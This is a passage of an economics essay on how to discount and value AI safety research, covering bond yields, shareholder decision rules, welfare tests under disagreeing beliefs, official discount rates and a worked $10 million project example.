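This estimate is compatible with modest bond yields, but it measures the beliefs of the executives who order data centres, not those of bond investors. These executives are probably more optimistic than the average investor, since optimists invest the most. They may also spend heavily because they fear losing their market to a rival, even if they expect the industry as a whole to earn a poor return. In that case, the growth they expect would be lower than this estimate.

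### What a fall in yields leaves open

If yields fell by 0.1 percentage points after an impressive model release, a funder who uses the yield only as a discount rate would value a safe payment in twenty years about 2% more. The value of safety research could change by far more, depending on why yields fell.

| What investors may have concluded | What it would mean for safety research |
|---|---|
| Extinction is less likely | There is less risk left to remove |
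| Extreme abundance is less likely | The risk of extinction may be unchanged |
| AI will displace the people who buy bonds | Protection for displaced workers is worth more |
| AI will enrich people who save a lot | An extra dollar for them is worth less, but survival may be worth as much as before |
| Government debt is safer | Nothing directly |

If the whole fall in yields came from a lower yearly risk of extinction, the chance of extinction within twenty years would be about two percentage points lower. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth roughly $200,000 per person before discounting. If the fall came from safer government debt instead, it would not be evidence about extinction risk.

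Christensen and Rudebusch looked for evidence of the various explanations in saving rates and in surveys of inflation forecasters, and found support for none of them. We would probably learn more by asking bond investors how likely they think rapid growth, displacement and extinction are than by studying yields around another thirty releases.

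## Whose beliefs should count when people disagree?

When other assets can reproduce a project's payoff, nobody has to decide whose beliefs count, because everyone who trades freely accepts the market price. Most safety research has no such price, so a company has to choose between its shareholders' valuations, and a government has to choose between those of its citizens. Economists broadly agree that a bet is not a gain for society just because both sides expect to win it, but their rules differ on how much agreement a risky project needs. A planner who averages across beliefs should value the whole project under each belief separately, then average the results.

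### What shareholders want from an AI company

The textbook rule is that managers should maximise profit, the market value of future output minus the cost of producing it. But output has no market value if it pays off only in states that people cannot trade claims on. *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (Grossman and Hart, 1979) points out that profit is then not well defined.

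Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, found that shareholders still agree on a decision if it does not change the set of returns available in the economy. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, explain that existing assets can then reproduce the new payoff, so every shareholder gives it the same value. This holds even if shareholders disagree about timelines.

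Without such assets, shareholders can disagree. In the earlier example, the worker valued a unit paid only under displacement at 0.67, and the owner valued it at 0.25. Suppose they are the only shareholders of a private AI company and cannot sell their shares. The company can spend 0.40 today on safety research that will earn it one unit if AI displaces workers, perhaps because governments would then buy only from companies with good safety records. The worker wants the company to fund the research, but the owner doesn't.

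In 1974 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed weighting each shareholder's valuation by their share of the company. If the worker owns 40%, the research is worth

0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.42,

so the company should go ahead. This rule finds the projects on which shareholders could strike a deal. The worker gains 0.107 from the research and the owner loses 0.09, so the worker could pay the owner 0.10 and both would be better off. If the worker owns only 10%, the research is worth 0.29 and no such deal is possible.

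Because shares change hands, the answer also depends on when shareholders are counted. Drèze's rule uses the views of those who own the company after trading, while Hart and Grossman's uses the views of those who owned it before. *The Dreze and Grossman-Hart criteria for production in incomplete markets*, by Crès and Tvede, compares the two. For an AI company about to list on the stock market, the choice of rule could determine the safety budget. Hart and Grossman's rule would use the views of founders and early investors, and Drèze's would use those of the pension funds and savers who buy their shares.

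Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, showed that shareholders can agree even when markets are incomplete, provided each company is negligible relative to the economy. A company that might bring about transformative AI does not meet this condition.

Survival benefits create a different kind of disagreement, because shareholders pay for research in proportion to their shares but each has only one life to save. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on the discovery from the earlier example, which lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million and is worth $10 to each shareholder. Someone who owns 1% of the company pays $10 million for the same $10 benefit that someone who owns a billionth gets for $1. Even if shareholders could compensate each other, the research would be worthwhile for them as a group only if there were more than 100 million of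 them.

The same research is worth $3.4 billion to Americans as a whole. Zierhut and Hara stress that agreement among shareholders does not show that a decision is good for society, because a social planner must also count people who own no shares.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Economists usually judge a change by the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the principle is wrong when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

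Mongin imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to destroy the old way of life. Everyone else wants it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to the old way of life. The whole country is in favour, but at least one of the two groups must be wrong. The same could happen with AI policy. Workers might support a subsidy for AI because they expect AI to raise their wages, while owners support it because they expect AI to replace the workers.

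Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. People's reasons are their beliefs about what will happen and the value they place on each outcome. In the bridge example these reasons conflict, so the planner has no grounds either for building the bridge or for refusing to build it.

Bets on timelines have the same structure. In the earlier example, investors with 10% of the wealth bet nearly everything they owned on a boom, and everyone else bet against them. Both groups preferred this to not trading, but only because each thought the other was wrong.

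Beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken, and when two people are sure of opposite things, at least one of them is wrong. This weakens the objection that adults are entitled to act on their own beliefs just as they are entitled to their own tastes.

### Testing a project without knowing who is right

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between two economists about a pillow's filling. Joe is 90% sure that it is natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it is not. They bet $100. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But the $100 only moves between them, so together they are certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

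In one test, a planner compares two options under every weighted average of people's beliefs, using the same belief for everyone each time. One option counts as better if it produces more total welfare under all of these beliefs.

With log utility and each group's wellbeing weighted by its wealth, the timeline bet lowers total welfare whether or not the boom comes, so the planner can reject it without taking a view on timelines. The loss is equivalent to cutting everyone's consumption by 85% if the boom comes and by 30% if it doesn't.

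A safety project is harder to judge because its benefit depends on the facts in dispute. Suppose half of a population thinks there is a 90% chance that dangerous AI will arrive within twenty years, and the other half thinks the chance is 10%. Suppose also that research is worth $1,000 today to each person if dangerous AI arrives in that time, and nothing if it doesn't. The research passes the test if it costs less than $100 per person, because it is then worth funding even if the sceptics are right about the odds. It fails if it costs more than $900 per person. At any cost in between, the test gives no ranking.

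Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge this gap with a second version of the bet, in which Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and cutting it open would protect the public. When their test is inconclusive, they advise against intervening. That advice is reasonable for a market in which people can still trade, but weaker for safety research, which private buyers would underfund even if everyone agreed about the risk. A planner can also drop beliefs that the evidence has ruled out. If the lowest reasonable estimate of the danger were 35% instead of 10%, research costing $300 per person would pass the test.

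Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a weaker test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the project given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief under which everyone would expect to gain. A bet on the price of oil between two risk-neutral people fails because, under any single belief, one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss. But an investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder is far more optimistic than the investor, because both would expect to gain under the founder's belief.

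Safety research is more like the start-up than the oil bet, because it protects both groups in the same future. Suppose it costs an average of $300 per person, with the worried half paying $520 each and the sceptics paying $80 each. The worried expect $900 each in benefits and the sceptics expect $100, so both groups favour it. Both would still gain if everyone thought the danger was 60% likely, so the project passes.

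*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule that everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. The uneven split fails this test because, by the sceptics' estimate, the worried pay $520 for $100 of benefits.

| Test | Everyone pays $90 | Everyone pays $300 | Worried pay $520, sceptics $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunnermeier and colleagues | Pass | No ranking | No ranking |
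| Gilboa and colleagues | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gayer and colleagues | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The second column fails the test of Gilboa and colleagues because the sceptics oppose the project. Expensive research can therefore pass the test only if the people who fear AI most pay most of the cost. The test also gives any group a veto, even if the evidence for its beliefs is poor.

Another weakness of their test that matters for AI is that the shared belief can be one nobody holds. In one of their examples, two people each have 2 and can invest it in a joint venture. Each is certain of ending up with 3 while the other gets nothing. Both consider a third state impossible, in which each would get 4. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, so the venture passes. But under every average of their actual beliefs, their total falls from 4 to 3. Gilboa and colleagues concede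 that adding a state of "eternal bliss" can make a failing project pass. Two AI companies in a reckless race could similarly defend it by pointing to a future so abundant that even the loser is rich.

The tests also rest on different premises. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, so the planner gives no weight to what people expect under their own beliefs. Doing so is harder to justify if people with different timelines are all reasoning well from different starting assumptions. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on Brunnermeier and colleagues' approach and studies how a planner should choose a belief when everyone's model of the world may be wrong.

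### Should the missing markets be opened?

If people agree about the odds, opening a market for displacement risk clearly helps, because the worker and the owner can insure each other. But people who disagree may use the same market to bet.

Suppose the worker thinks the chance of displacement is only 5%, while the owner thinks it is 80%. If they can trade only a bond, they both value it at 0.70, so they do not trade. Once they can trade claims on displacement, the worker sells protection instead of buying it.

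| Later consumption | Bond only | New market, both think 50% | New market, worker thinks 5% and owner 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, if workers share the gains | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.80 |
| Worker, if AI displaces workers | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.17 |
| Owner, if workers share the gains | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Owner, if AI displaces workers | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.58 |

In the last column, the worker has taken on more of the risk that the market was supposed to cover. Both people expect to gain, but if we weight them equally, total welfare falls in both states, so the new market fails the test of Brunnermeier and colleagues. It also fails the test of Gilboa and colleagues, because there is no shared belief under which both would expect to gain. The worker would need to put the chance of displacement below about 12%, and the owner would need to put it above 72%.

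Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, prove a general version of this problem. If two people disagree about the odds, the outcome of complete markets cannot be optimal, whichever probabilities are true. Under a single set of probabilities, efficient sharing depends only on the total available in each state, but people who disagree shift their consumption towards the states they each consider likely.

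This doesn't mean that every restriction on trade helps. In an example from Blume and colleagues, two people have log utility, and one thinks the first of two states has a 60% chance while the other thinks it has a 40% chance. Trade gives each of them 0.6 in the state they think more likely and 0.4 in the other. A planner could instead give each of them 0.5 in both states, but both would be better off only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one of them does better with the trade. Blume and colleagues therefore simulate economies with restrictions such as borrowing limits and trading costs, and look for those that improve welfare across a wide range of true probabilities.

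Speculation can also benefit people who don't trade. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that people who disagree have more reason to gather information, some of which reaches everyone through prices. A large market on AI timelines might therefore help safety funders even if it harmed the people who traded in it. Insurance that workers can buy but not sell would keep most of the protection without encouraging them to bet their wages. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund that acted on an unusual AI timeline would be betting the savings of members who may not share it.

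### Averaging discount rates

A government that has to choose a discount rate could simply average people's answers. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, did this with a survey of 2,160 economists, who named the real interest rate they would use for climate projects. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Weitzman averaged the discount factors, not the rates:

discount factor after t years = average of e^(−rᵢt),

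where rᵢ is person i's rate. Suppose half the experts choose 1% and half choose 7%. After ten years the two discount factors are 0.905 and 0.497, which average 0.701, equivalent to a rate of 3.6%. After fifty years they are 0.607 and 0.030, and the average of 0.318 is equivalent to a rate of only 2.3%.

The effective discount rate falls for more distant benefits because people with high rates put almost no value on them, so the average increasingly reflects people with low rates. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run as a dictatorship of the patient. Weitzman called his method gamma discounting because the economists' answers to his survey closely fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The fitted curve gives a rate of 4% for next year, 3.3% for thirty years ahead and 1.3% for four hundred. Markets with log investors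 average in the same way, but they weight people by wealth, whereas Weitzman weighted each economist equally.

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, argue that this method suits only one reading of the survey. The economists may have been giving ethical opinions about how much future people matter, in which case asking more of them would not settle anything. Or they may have been forecasting future interest rates. Forecasts contain errors, and independent errors tend to cancel out. If n unbiased experts make independent forecasts with variance σ², the rate for t years ahead is approximately

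average forecast − ½σ²t/n.

With a hundred such experts, split evenly between 1% and 7%, the fifty-year rate is 3.98% instead of 2.3%, so a payment of 1 in fifty years is worth 0.14 today instead of 0.32. Real experts are not fully independent, because they read the same research and make some of the same mistakes. But even if Weitzman's whole sample contained only as much information as twelve independent experts, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. The estimated harm from a ton of carbon is three times as high under gamma discounting as under this alternative.

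In 2014, the economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner defended averaging when the disagreement is ethical. They argued that people can legitimately hold different rates of pure time preference, so a planner should combine those rates fairly instead of searching for the correct one. Combining them efficiently produces a rate that declines over time towards the lowest rate in the population. Other fair procedures give different answers. Freeman and Groom cite Heal's earlier point that majority voting would select the median rate, which need not decline.

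People disagree about AI over both values and facts. Two people may differ on ρ because they care differently about future generations, and on timelines because they read the evidence differently. But only the disagreement about timelines will eventually be settled by events. Until then, pooling forecasts will not remove much of the uncertainty, because nobody has observed transformative AI and forecasters' errors probably have common causes.

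Averaging can also waste information, as Mongin shows with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. A planner then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. Someone who drew white will assume that the other person drew black, and answer "probably odd". If both give this answer, the planner can work out that both drew white, so the number is even. Averaging their probabilities would still make odd seem more likely. Similarly, if two AI companies had each privately solved half of a problem, each might forecast slow progress, while anyone who knew about both halves would expect fast progress. So a planner should find out why forecasters disagree before averaging their forecasts.

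### Why the average has to come last

Even a well-chosen average discount rate can badly misprice safety research. A person's timeline affects both how much they discount later benefits and how likely they think the research is to produce them. Averaging the discount rates and the probabilities separately ignores this connection.

This example reuses the 20-year case from the discussion of investor disagreement, with log utility and ρ = 1%. In the ordinary future, consumption grows by 2% a year throughout, and M is 0.549. In the other future, growth jumps to 30% after ten years, and M is 0.033. One forecaster gives the boom a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, and the planner trusts them equally. The table shows the present value of four benefits that would arrive in twenty years. The first three values are in units of consumption today, and the last is in life-years today, assuming that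 a year of life stays equally good.

| Benefit | Short timeline (90%) | Long timeline (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for certain | 0.085 | 0.497 | 0.291 |
| One unit only if the boom comes | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| One unit only if it doesn't | 0.055 | 0.494 | 0.274 |
| One life-year only if the boom comes | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Gamma discounting would use the average for the certain unit, 0.291, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 6.2% a year. Multiplying 0.291 by the average chance of a boom, 50%, gives 0.146 for each of the other three benefits.

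The shortcut gives a value nearly nine times too high for research that makes people richer in a boom. The forecaster who expects this research to pay off also expects people to be rich by then. Most of the value of the certain unit, however, comes from the forecaster who doubts the boom will happen. For slow research that is useful only if there is still no boom in twenty years, the shortcut gives about half the right value. For research that saves lives in the boom, it gives little more than a third of the right value, because it discounts lives as if they were consumption.

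Letting each forecaster apply their own safe rate is better, but still not enough. A unit paid only in the boom would be worth 0.9 × 0.085 = 0.076 to the first forecaster and 0.1 × 0.497 = 0.050 to the second. The average of 0.063 is almost four times too high, because a safe rate doesn't account for the unit arriving when people are rich. Each forecaster has to multiply the chance of each future by M and the payoff in that future, and add up the results, before the planner averages the totals.

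In this example, the planner would get the same answer by first averaging the two probabilities of a boom and then valuing the project in each future. This works because the forecasters agree on M once the future is known. If they also disagreed about ρ or γ, this shortcut would fail too.

The planner must also apply each belief to everyone who gains or loses, instead of letting each person value their own part of the project. In the pillow bet, Joe's and Bob's own expectations add up to a gain of $70. Valuing the whole bet under either man's belief gives a loss of $50, so the average is also a loss of $50.

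## What should a funder of safety research use in practice?

A funder should use a market rate to discount a project's costs and any benefits that money could still buy later. It should value other benefits separately in each possible future, and value survival separately from consumption. For a $10 million project, using a market rate and valuing each future separately can lead to opposite decisions.

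### The case for refusing anything worse than bonds

Suppose a foundation can put $10 million into ten-year inflation-indexed bonds at a real yield of 2.9%. After ten years, it will have $13.3 million in today's dollars. By the opportunity-cost argument, it should turn down a $10 million project that delivers something in ten years that it could then buy for $12 million in today's dollars.

This argument does not depend on anyone's timeline or ethics. A funder who cares about people in 2036 as much as people today should still refuse the project, because the bonds would do more for the people of 2036. Under this argument, funders also cannot justify a project they like by choosing a low discount rate. Resources for the Future's *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis* similarly argues that households are unlikely to want a government project that returns less than they could earn themselves.

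The bond rate is also right for costs that fall due later. A promise to pay a laboratory $1 million in three years costs about $918,000 today, because that amount invested in bonds will cover the payment. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes rates for this kind of decision. Its March rates (OMB 2026), such as 2.0% after inflation over thirty years, are for comparing a lease with a purchase or finding the cheapest way to reach a given goal. OMB says not to use them for regulatory analysis or for benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

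### When money cannot buy the benefit later

The argument for bonds assumes that the foundation can still buy the benefit later. Suppose the research takes three years and the mean wait for transformative AI is ten years. If the foundation starts now, it has a 74% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If it holds bonds for ten years first, the chance falls to 27%, and the extra $3.3 million does not make up for that.

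Money might buy more research after advanced AI arrives, because AI systems could do in days what takes people years. That would favour waiting to spend, but only if people could trust those systems to do safety research and still had time to act on the results.

Survival is an even clearer exception, since money saved in bonds is useless after extinction. Health economists have a milder version of this problem. "You can't trade, save, or bank health like money," says Hayden Holmes in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, but a health service can at least save money and treat more patients later.

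Bonds can also be the wrong comparison when money keeps its value. Suppose each dollar of research has a 20% chance of delivering $5.50 to displaced workers in ten years, and otherwise delivers nothing. The average payoff is $1.10, less than the $1.33 from bonds. But the research is the better choice if an extra dollar is worth at least 1.3 times as much to those workers under displacement as without it. With log utility, that means displacement must lower their consumption by at least about 22%. A funder who can buy AI shares should compare the research with those too, because they may also pay well under displacement.

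### What a dollar of cost is worth

Taxes and public borrowing displace some private investment, a cost that the government's borrowing rate does not reflect. That investment may earn 7% a year before tax, while households discount their consumption at 3%. *More appropriate discounting* (Moore, Boardman and Vining, 2013) describes two responses. Burgess and Zerbe recommend discounting public projects at 6–8%, the return on the investment those projects displace. Moore and colleagues would instead discount at the households' rate and adjust the projects' costs to account for the displaced investment.

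The correction is called the shadow price of capital, meaning how much consumption people lose when a dollar of private investment disappears. David Bradford set out the method in 1975, and Robert Lind developed it further in 1982. In the simplest case, a dollar of investment yields 7 cents a year forever and its owner consumes the whole yield. At a 3% discount rate, that income is worth 0.07/0.03 = $2.33. If 20 cents of each tax dollar would have gone into such investments and 80 cents into consumption, the dollar costs society

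0.80 + 0.20 × 2.33 = $1.27.

The true figure depends on how fast capital wears out and how much of the return its owners reinvest. But the method separates the project's cost, which depends on the return on capital, from the value of a later benefit to households, which depends on their own trade-off between present and future consumption. A 7% discount rate mixes the two.

Suppose all of a project's cost comes out of private investment, so that each dollar of cost counts as $2.33. A benefit of $100 in fifty years is worth $22.81 today at 3%, which justifies spending up to 22.81/2.33 = $9.78. Discounting at 7% without correcting the cost would put the limit at $3.39. For a $100 benefit in ten years, the correct limit is $31.89, while the 7% rate gives $50.83. In this example, a 7% rate overvalues benefits that come within about 22 years and undervalues later ones. With short timelines, therefore,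 correcting the costs can make it harder for safety research to pass a cost-benefit test.

The rate that gives the right limit depends on when the benefit arrives. In the example, it is 12% for a benefit in ten years, 4.8% for one in fifty and 3.4% for one in two hundred. Li and Pizer (2018), in *The Discount Rate for Public Policy over the Distant Future*, prove more generally that the correct rate approaches the households' rate as benefits move further into the future. For climate damage from carbon dioxide, they find that the correct rate is within half a percentage point of the households' rate.

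When a foundation makes a safety grant with money it would otherwise give to another charity, it gives up the good that charity would have done. A company that funds safety research gives up the return its shareholders could have earned on an investment with the same risks.

### Official rates in 2026

The United States has returned to its older discount rates of 3% and 7%, which were set in 2003 by Circular A-4, the government's guide to analysing regulations. According to Resources for the Future's *The Shadow Price of Capital*, the 3% represents households' trade-offs and the 7% the return on private investment. The 2003 circular called the shadow price method "analytically preferred" but told agencies to use the two rates.

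A revised circular in November 2023 replaced both with a single rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for benefits about 150 years away. To calculate the decline, OMB simulated 100,000 paths for the interest rate and averaged the discount factors, as Weitzman did with the economists' answers. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* traces the reversal to an executive order on deregulation. The reversal cut the official value of a benefit due in twenty years by 18% at the 3% rate and by 62% at the 7% rate.

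Britain has moved towards lower discount rates. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the February edition of the government's guide to judging projects, used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. In the autumn, the government cut the headline rate to 3% after the review by Freeman and Groom. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

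Freeman and Groom get their 3% discount rate by adding a 2% safe rate and a 1% premium for the risk that a typical project pays off mainly in good times. Their model of social welfare gives a safe rate of 1.875%, close to the 1.7% to 2.2% that British inflation-linked government bonds yielded in June 2026. They find this reassuring and think people often exaggerate the gap between market and welfare rates. For an ordinary road or hospital, a funder can get roughly the right rate by adding a modest risk premium to a bond yield.

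Safety research is closer to their exceptions. They recommend 1.5% for projects that protect society in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation. At that rate, a benefit twenty years away is worth about 10% more than it would be at the safe rate. This correction is in the right direction but may be too small, because the worker in the earlier example valued protection against displacement a third more than the bond rate implied.

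For the largest projects, which might change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard discount rate and recommend calculating the effect on welfare directly. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, they prefer real options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open. A programme meant to change how transformative AI turns out seems to fit both cases, even if its budget is small.

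### Spend now or invest?

A fund set up only for AI safety has no other charity to compare with, but it can still wait. A dollar spent now can help whenever AI arrives. If the fund invests the dollar for n years at a return r, it will have e^(rn) dollars, but they are useless if AI arrives first. Let λ again be the yearly hazard of arrival. If a dollar of research stays equally productive, then

value of waiting / value of spending now = e^((r − λ − ρ)n).

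Delaying is better only if r is greater than λ + ρ. With r = 3% and ρ = 1%, the mean wait, 1/λ, would have to be more than fifty years. If the mean wait is ten years, delaying by five years loses a third of the value. Research would need to become 8% more productive each year to offset that loss, which could happen if researchers learn more by studying later, more dangerous systems.

There are only so many good researchers to hire in a year, so spending the whole fund at once, as the formula suggests, would bring diminishing returns. If the benefit of each year's spending rises with the logarithm of the amount spent, the best plan is to spend a fraction λ + ρ of the fund every year. That is 11% for a mean wait of ten years and 3% for a mean wait of fifty. At 3%, the fund spends exactly its interest and keeps its capital.

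Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting. A philanthropist who weights all years equally is more patient than most savers, and so gains from investing at an interest rate that reflects their impatience. Without transformative AI, a fund with ρ = 0.2% would spend 0.2% of its capital a year under the log rule. A 10% annual hazard of transformative AI raises that to 10.2%, so patience makes very little difference when the chance to use the money may soon disappear.

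In a more detailed study, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that safety funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest. These figures reflect the timelines and budgets of 2022, but the modest gain suggests that a fund that spends too slowly loses some, but not most, of its impact.

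In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, money builds up two stocks, safety research and influence over AI development, both with diminishing returns. The model also allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives, when the funder learns the date and wants to spend whatever is left. The discount rate is 2%. One reader commented that this was far too high, taking it to represent extinction risks other than AI. By the rule above, lowering it to zero would reduce annual spending by only 2% of the fund.

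The assumption about what money can do after AI arrives matters more. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* sets the value of leftover capital equal to its logarithm and has all safety donors choose a budget once a decade for two centuries. Shorter timelines still call for faster spending. In an earlier version of the model, which gave leftover capital no value, donors spent much more of the budget each decade.

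The arrival date may also be partly a choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. If developers did pause, a fund with money in reserve could pay for tests on the finished system. This is a reason to keep some money back, but only for work that can be done during the pause.

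### One project for a government

The rest of this section values one imaginary project. It costs $10 million today and takes three years. Once finished, it has a 5% chance each year of becoming out of date or of duplicating something others would have discovered anyway. If it is ready and still useful when transformative AI arrives, it lowers the risk of human extinction by one in 100 million. This figure is a guess, but a cautious one compared with Shulman and Thornley's package of measures, which would lower risk two and a half times as much per dollar.

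There are two timelines, each with a constant yearly hazard. The short one has a mean wait of ten years and a median arrival date in late 2033, about a year later than the Metaculus forecast. The long one has a mean wait of fifty years, which gives a 23% chance of arrival by 2039 and 38% by 2050, close to the median expert's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

Utility is logarithmic, ρ is 1%, and consumption grows by 2% a year before arrival. The safe rate is therefore 3%, roughly the current yield. Any extra consumption comes ten years after arrival.

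| Outcome after arrival | Chance | What the research adds | Value of a unit, seen from the day of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a boom with 30% growth | 50% | $40 million of goods | 0.045 |
| AI displaces workers and halves their consumption | 45% | $4 million of goods for them | 1.81 |
| Extinction | 5% | A slightly lower chance of this outcome | Not applicable |

The US government counts 340 million Americans at $10 million each, so the lower risk is worth $34 million before any allowance for the wait. Because the value of life rises with income, only ρ discounts this benefit. Under the short timeline, the earlier formula for research that needs three years of work, with the 5% yearly risk of obsolescence added, gives a discount factor of

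e^(−3 × 0.11) × 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.45.

Multiplying by $34 million gives $15.3 million. The consumption benefits use the same formula, with 3% instead of 1% and the values in the table above. The next table compares the results with those of an analyst who discounts every expected benefit at 3%. Figures are rounded and in millions of dollars.

| Benefit | Short timeline, by state | Long timeline, by state | Short timeline, all at 3% | Long timeline, all at 3% |
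|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 15.3 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| Goods in a boom | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Goods for displaced workers | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 16.8 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 8.6 |

The totals are close only because the errors offset each other. The single rate overvalues goods for very rich people by a factor of about sixteen, and undervalues both survival and help for displaced workers.

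With the shadow price of capital from above, the $10 million costs society $12.7 million, so the project is worth funding under the short timeline but not under the long one. HM Treasury calls the point at which a project stops being worthwhile a switching value, and requires analysts to calculate it for their preferred option. Here the switching value is a 50% probability that the short timeline is right, and the government should fund the project if it thinks the probability is at least that high.

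An analyst who discounted everything at 3% and counted the cost as $10 million would need a 13% chance of the short timeline to justify funding the research. At 7%, the other official US rate, the analyst would need a 70% chance. For anyone whose estimate lies between 13% and 70%, the choice between two rates in the same official document could determine whether the research is worth funding.

The effectiveness of the research matters even more. If the government considers the two timelines equally likely, and the reduction in risk could be anything from one to a hundred in a billion, the benefit ranges from $2 million to $116 million. The project breaks even at a reduction of 7 in a billion under the short timeline and 15 in a billion under the long one. Shulman and Thornley's ratio, 25 in a billion, would justify the project under either timeline. The original ten in a billion would too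 if the government also counted as many future people as are alive now. The government would learn more from studying what past safety research achieved than from refining its discount rate.

### The same project for a philanthropist

Suppose a philanthropist cares equally about everyone in the world and could otherwise save a life for $5,000, for instance by preventing malaria. The $10 million would save 2,000 people. If each of them lives another forty years, they gain 80,000 years of life in total.

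If the philanthropist counts only people alive today, the safety project protects 8.2 billion people. With no pure time preference, it saves 40 lives in expectation under the short timeline and 22 under the long one, far fewer than malaria funding would save. To match malaria funding, the research would have to lower extinction risk by about 500 in a billion, even with short timelines.

Counting later generations can reverse the decision. Suppose humanity would continue at its present size for Y years after surviving the arrival of AI. Under the short timeline, the project then saves about 40Y years of life and beats malaria prevention if Y is more than about 2,000. Under the long timeline, it saves about 22Y years of life, and Y must be more than about 3,600. So this philanthropist has to decide whether future people count and how long humanity is likely to last, and bond yields don't help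 with either question.

Discounting life-years at 3% would unintentionally decide the choice between safety research and malaria prevention. Even an endless future would be worth only 33 years of life for today's population, so malaria prevention would come out ahead by a factor of about 45, no matter how long the philanthropist expected humanity to survive.

A philanthropist whose money is reserved for AI safety has a simpler choice between funding the project now and investing the money to spend on safety later. If the project is delayed five years, it keeps 67% of its value under the short timeline and all of it under the long one. A philanthropist who gives the short timeline any probability therefore has a reason to fund the project now, unless better projects are likely to appear soon.

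### The same project for a company

An AI company counts the research's benefits to its shareholders. Suppose the project would earn the company an extra $100 million in the boom, ten years after arrival, because customers trust its systems more. Most of this would come at the expense of rivals, which is why it exceeds the $40 million gain to the public.

Discounted at 3%, the profit is worth $13.9 million under the short timeline and $6.4 million under the long one. Together with a small survival benefit, this would justify the project if the short timeline were at least 45% likely. But shareholders would receive the money when they are twenty times richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. Accounting for this, the profit is worth about $850,000 under the short timeline. If the company has ten million shareholders who value their own lives as much as other Americans do, the lower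 risk of extinction is worth another $450,000 to them. The total of $1.3 million is far below the project's cost.

Even with the short timeline, the project is worth $10 million to the company's shareholders only if their consumption grows by less than about 6% a year in the decade after arrival. The company could still have good reasons to go ahead, such as customers who will pay for reliability next year or a government that shares the cost. Under the short timeline, the government would gain by paying most of it.
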